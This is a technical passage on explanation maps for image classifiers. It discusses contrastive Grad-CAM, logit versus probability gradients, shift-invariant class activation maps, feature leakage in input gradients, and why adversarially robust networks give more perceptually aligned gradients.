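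In one example, the network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for that species and 0.731 for the northern fulmar. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the areas this method marked as evidence against the albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but lowered it to 0.013. Blurring the areas marked by the contrastive version of Grad-CAM raised it to 0.835.

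*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) confirmed the effect on bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. When only the top two classes were considered, the second had an average probability of 0.288. Blurring everything except the areas that favoured the second class raised this to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. In a separate test on pretrained ImageNet networks, tiny pixel changes along the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit, while changes along the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy.

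They also tried FullGrad, after removing the absolute values so that positive and negative scores could cancel. The maps came out entirely negative, and the difference between classes was visible only after normalization. Contrasting classes removes the shift from the full-gradient decomposition, but one still has to choose how to display the result as an image.

### When the network is very confident

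Suppose the logits are 12, 2 and 1. The first class then has a probability of about 0.99994, and the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is about 0.00006. The gradient of the probability is therefore tiny, and so is the gradient of the log probability, which has the factor 1 − p_c. *GAUGE* (2026), a classification method that combines several kinds of data, uses the logit for this reason. Srinivas and Fleuret worry that for confident predictions, noise left over from training could easily dominate the gradient of the loss.

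The small factor matters less for a plain gradient map of one image, because software rescales the map for display. We can also avoid the factor by computing the weighted contrast directly from the logits. The scale matters more when a method averages over many inputs, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do. When we take gradients of probabilities, an input at which p_c is 0.5 has a factor of 0.25, about 4,000 times as large as in the example, so uncertain inputs can dominate the average.

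Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that follow a path, such as integrated gradients. They found that replacing probabilities with their logarithms made hardly any visible difference for Grad-CAM. This is expected because, for a given image, the two gradients differ only by the factor p_c, the probability of class c.

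The contrast also has a weakness when confidence is high. If the logits are 12, 2 and 1, the two rival classes have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Swapping the rivals' logits reverses these weights but leaves the probability of the first class unchanged. The map of a near-certain prediction can therefore depend on which of two very unlikely classes ranks second, and training does little to determine that order.

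### Contrast in class activation maps

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, apply the same argument to class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. They add a number δ to the weights that connect one channel of the last convolutional layer to every class. The probabilities do not change, but each class's map gains δ times that channel's feature map. A large enough negative δ can make a highlighted area disappear.

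Their solution is to train a second output layer on the same features, with an independent yes-or-no classifier for each class. Adding the same amount to every logit would change these classifiers' probabilities, so training now constrains that shift. In a test of how well Grad-CAM locates objects in ImageNet photographs, using the second layer raised the score from 37.04 to 44.68 on VGG-16 but lowered it from 41.14 to 40.34 on ResNet-50. The new map also explains the second layer, not the original layer that still makes the prediction, and the two layers may rely on different features.

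Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, keep the original classifier and subtract maps instead. They start with HiResCAM, which multiplies activations by gradients position by position. If the last layer is linear and has no biases, the scores in the map A_k add up to the logit of class k. Adding any matrix M to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, but M cancels in the differences A_k − A_j. These differences also determine the probability:

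p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(−S_kj)

where S_kj is the sum of all the scores in A_k − A_j. For two classes whose map difference adds up to 1, for example, this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A position where all the differences are zero contributes nothing to the prediction, though each position in the last layer receives input from a large part of the photograph.

Setpal and Liu use these differences to train classifiers that rely less on the background. In one example, a ResNet-50 learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs that always showed the birds in their usual habitat. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the habitats were swapped. A penalty on the background scores of an ordinary map might not help, because the network could satisfy it by shifting all the maps without changing any prediction. A penalty on the differences can't be satisfied this way. Setpal and Liu report consistent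 improvements on several data sets.

### Features from other images

Contrasting classes does not solve every problem with gradients. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images from two blocks stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged. Yet the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary perceptron highlighted both blocks.

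Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this hypothesis, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern, as predicted.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let an image have ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The function

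f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five positions. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage is not limited to linear functions. For data of this kind, they show that among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at all the positions where the signal could be, and zero elsewhere. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved in the same way. The theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, which a common shift cannot affect, so switching from logits to probabilities would not help.

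The gradient is correct here, because raising x₂ would raise the output even if the signal is at x₁. It misleads only someone who wants to know which part of this image produced the prediction. Gradient times input would identify that part correctly in the simplified case, because the empty positions contain zeros. It would not be enough for the two-block images, where the pattern has bright pixels too.

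On ordinary images, Shah and colleagues kept either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels and trained new networks on each set. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the new networks were more accurate with the lowest-scoring pixels whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the image. For a perceptron trained on house numbers, the new networks were more accurate with the highest-scoring pixels. As described earlier, a retrained network may use different features from the original, so the two-block images are clearer evidence.

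### Gradients of robust networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after small changes to the pixels, chosen to be as harmful as possible. In the two-block experiment, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. On all four ordinary data sets, the pixels these gradients scored highest were also more useful than the ones they scored lowest.

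The simplified example suggests why. Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35. If x₁ = 1 and the other numbers are zero, lowering all five relevant numbers reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the linear classifier fails. The function

f(x) = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.5)], with j from 1 to 5

resists the attack, because it ignores numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. For the same reason, its gradient is 1 at the position of the signal and 0 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a network to withstand changes of 0.35.

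Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general account. Real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible images, and they treat this part as a curved surface, or manifold. At each image, the gradient has one component along the surface and another pointing away from it. For very small random noise, the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise equals

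‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

For example, if the gradient's components along and away from the surface are 3 and 4, the component away from the surface accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If a network is insensitive to changes away from the surface, its gradient points almost entirely along the surface, towards other realistic images.

They also divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only the signal. This refines the earlier idea about densities, because a realistic density of whole images would have to include the distractors. But the signal includes anything that predicts the label in the data. If wolves always appear on snow, the snow is part of the signal, and a gradient that marks it is correct.

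Methods for making networks robust usually penalize sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the penalty still mainly reduces sensitivity away from the surface, because reducing sensitivity along the surface makes the classes harder to tell apart. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. As they increased the penalty, sensitivity away from the surface fell first. Sensitivity along the surface fell later, and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

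Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with gradients of the log-density estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and found that the similarity peaked at intermediate levels of robustness. This comparison shows whether a gradient resembles the structure of real images, not what the network uses. They chose it because nobody has the best possible classifier to compare with, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect.

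Robust training therefore produces a different network with more readable gradients, but it does not repair an existing network's map or prevent manipulation. Heo and colleagues redirected the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the frame of the picture, while the network largely kept its accuracy on normal and attacked images. Adversarial training cannot rule out a common shift of the logits because it works through the loss, which such a shift leaves unchanged. A penalty on the logit's gradient does discourage these shifts. In the three-input example, the penalty would favour (1, 0, 0) over (1, 0, 10), which is a reason to prefer it if one has to use logit gradients at all.
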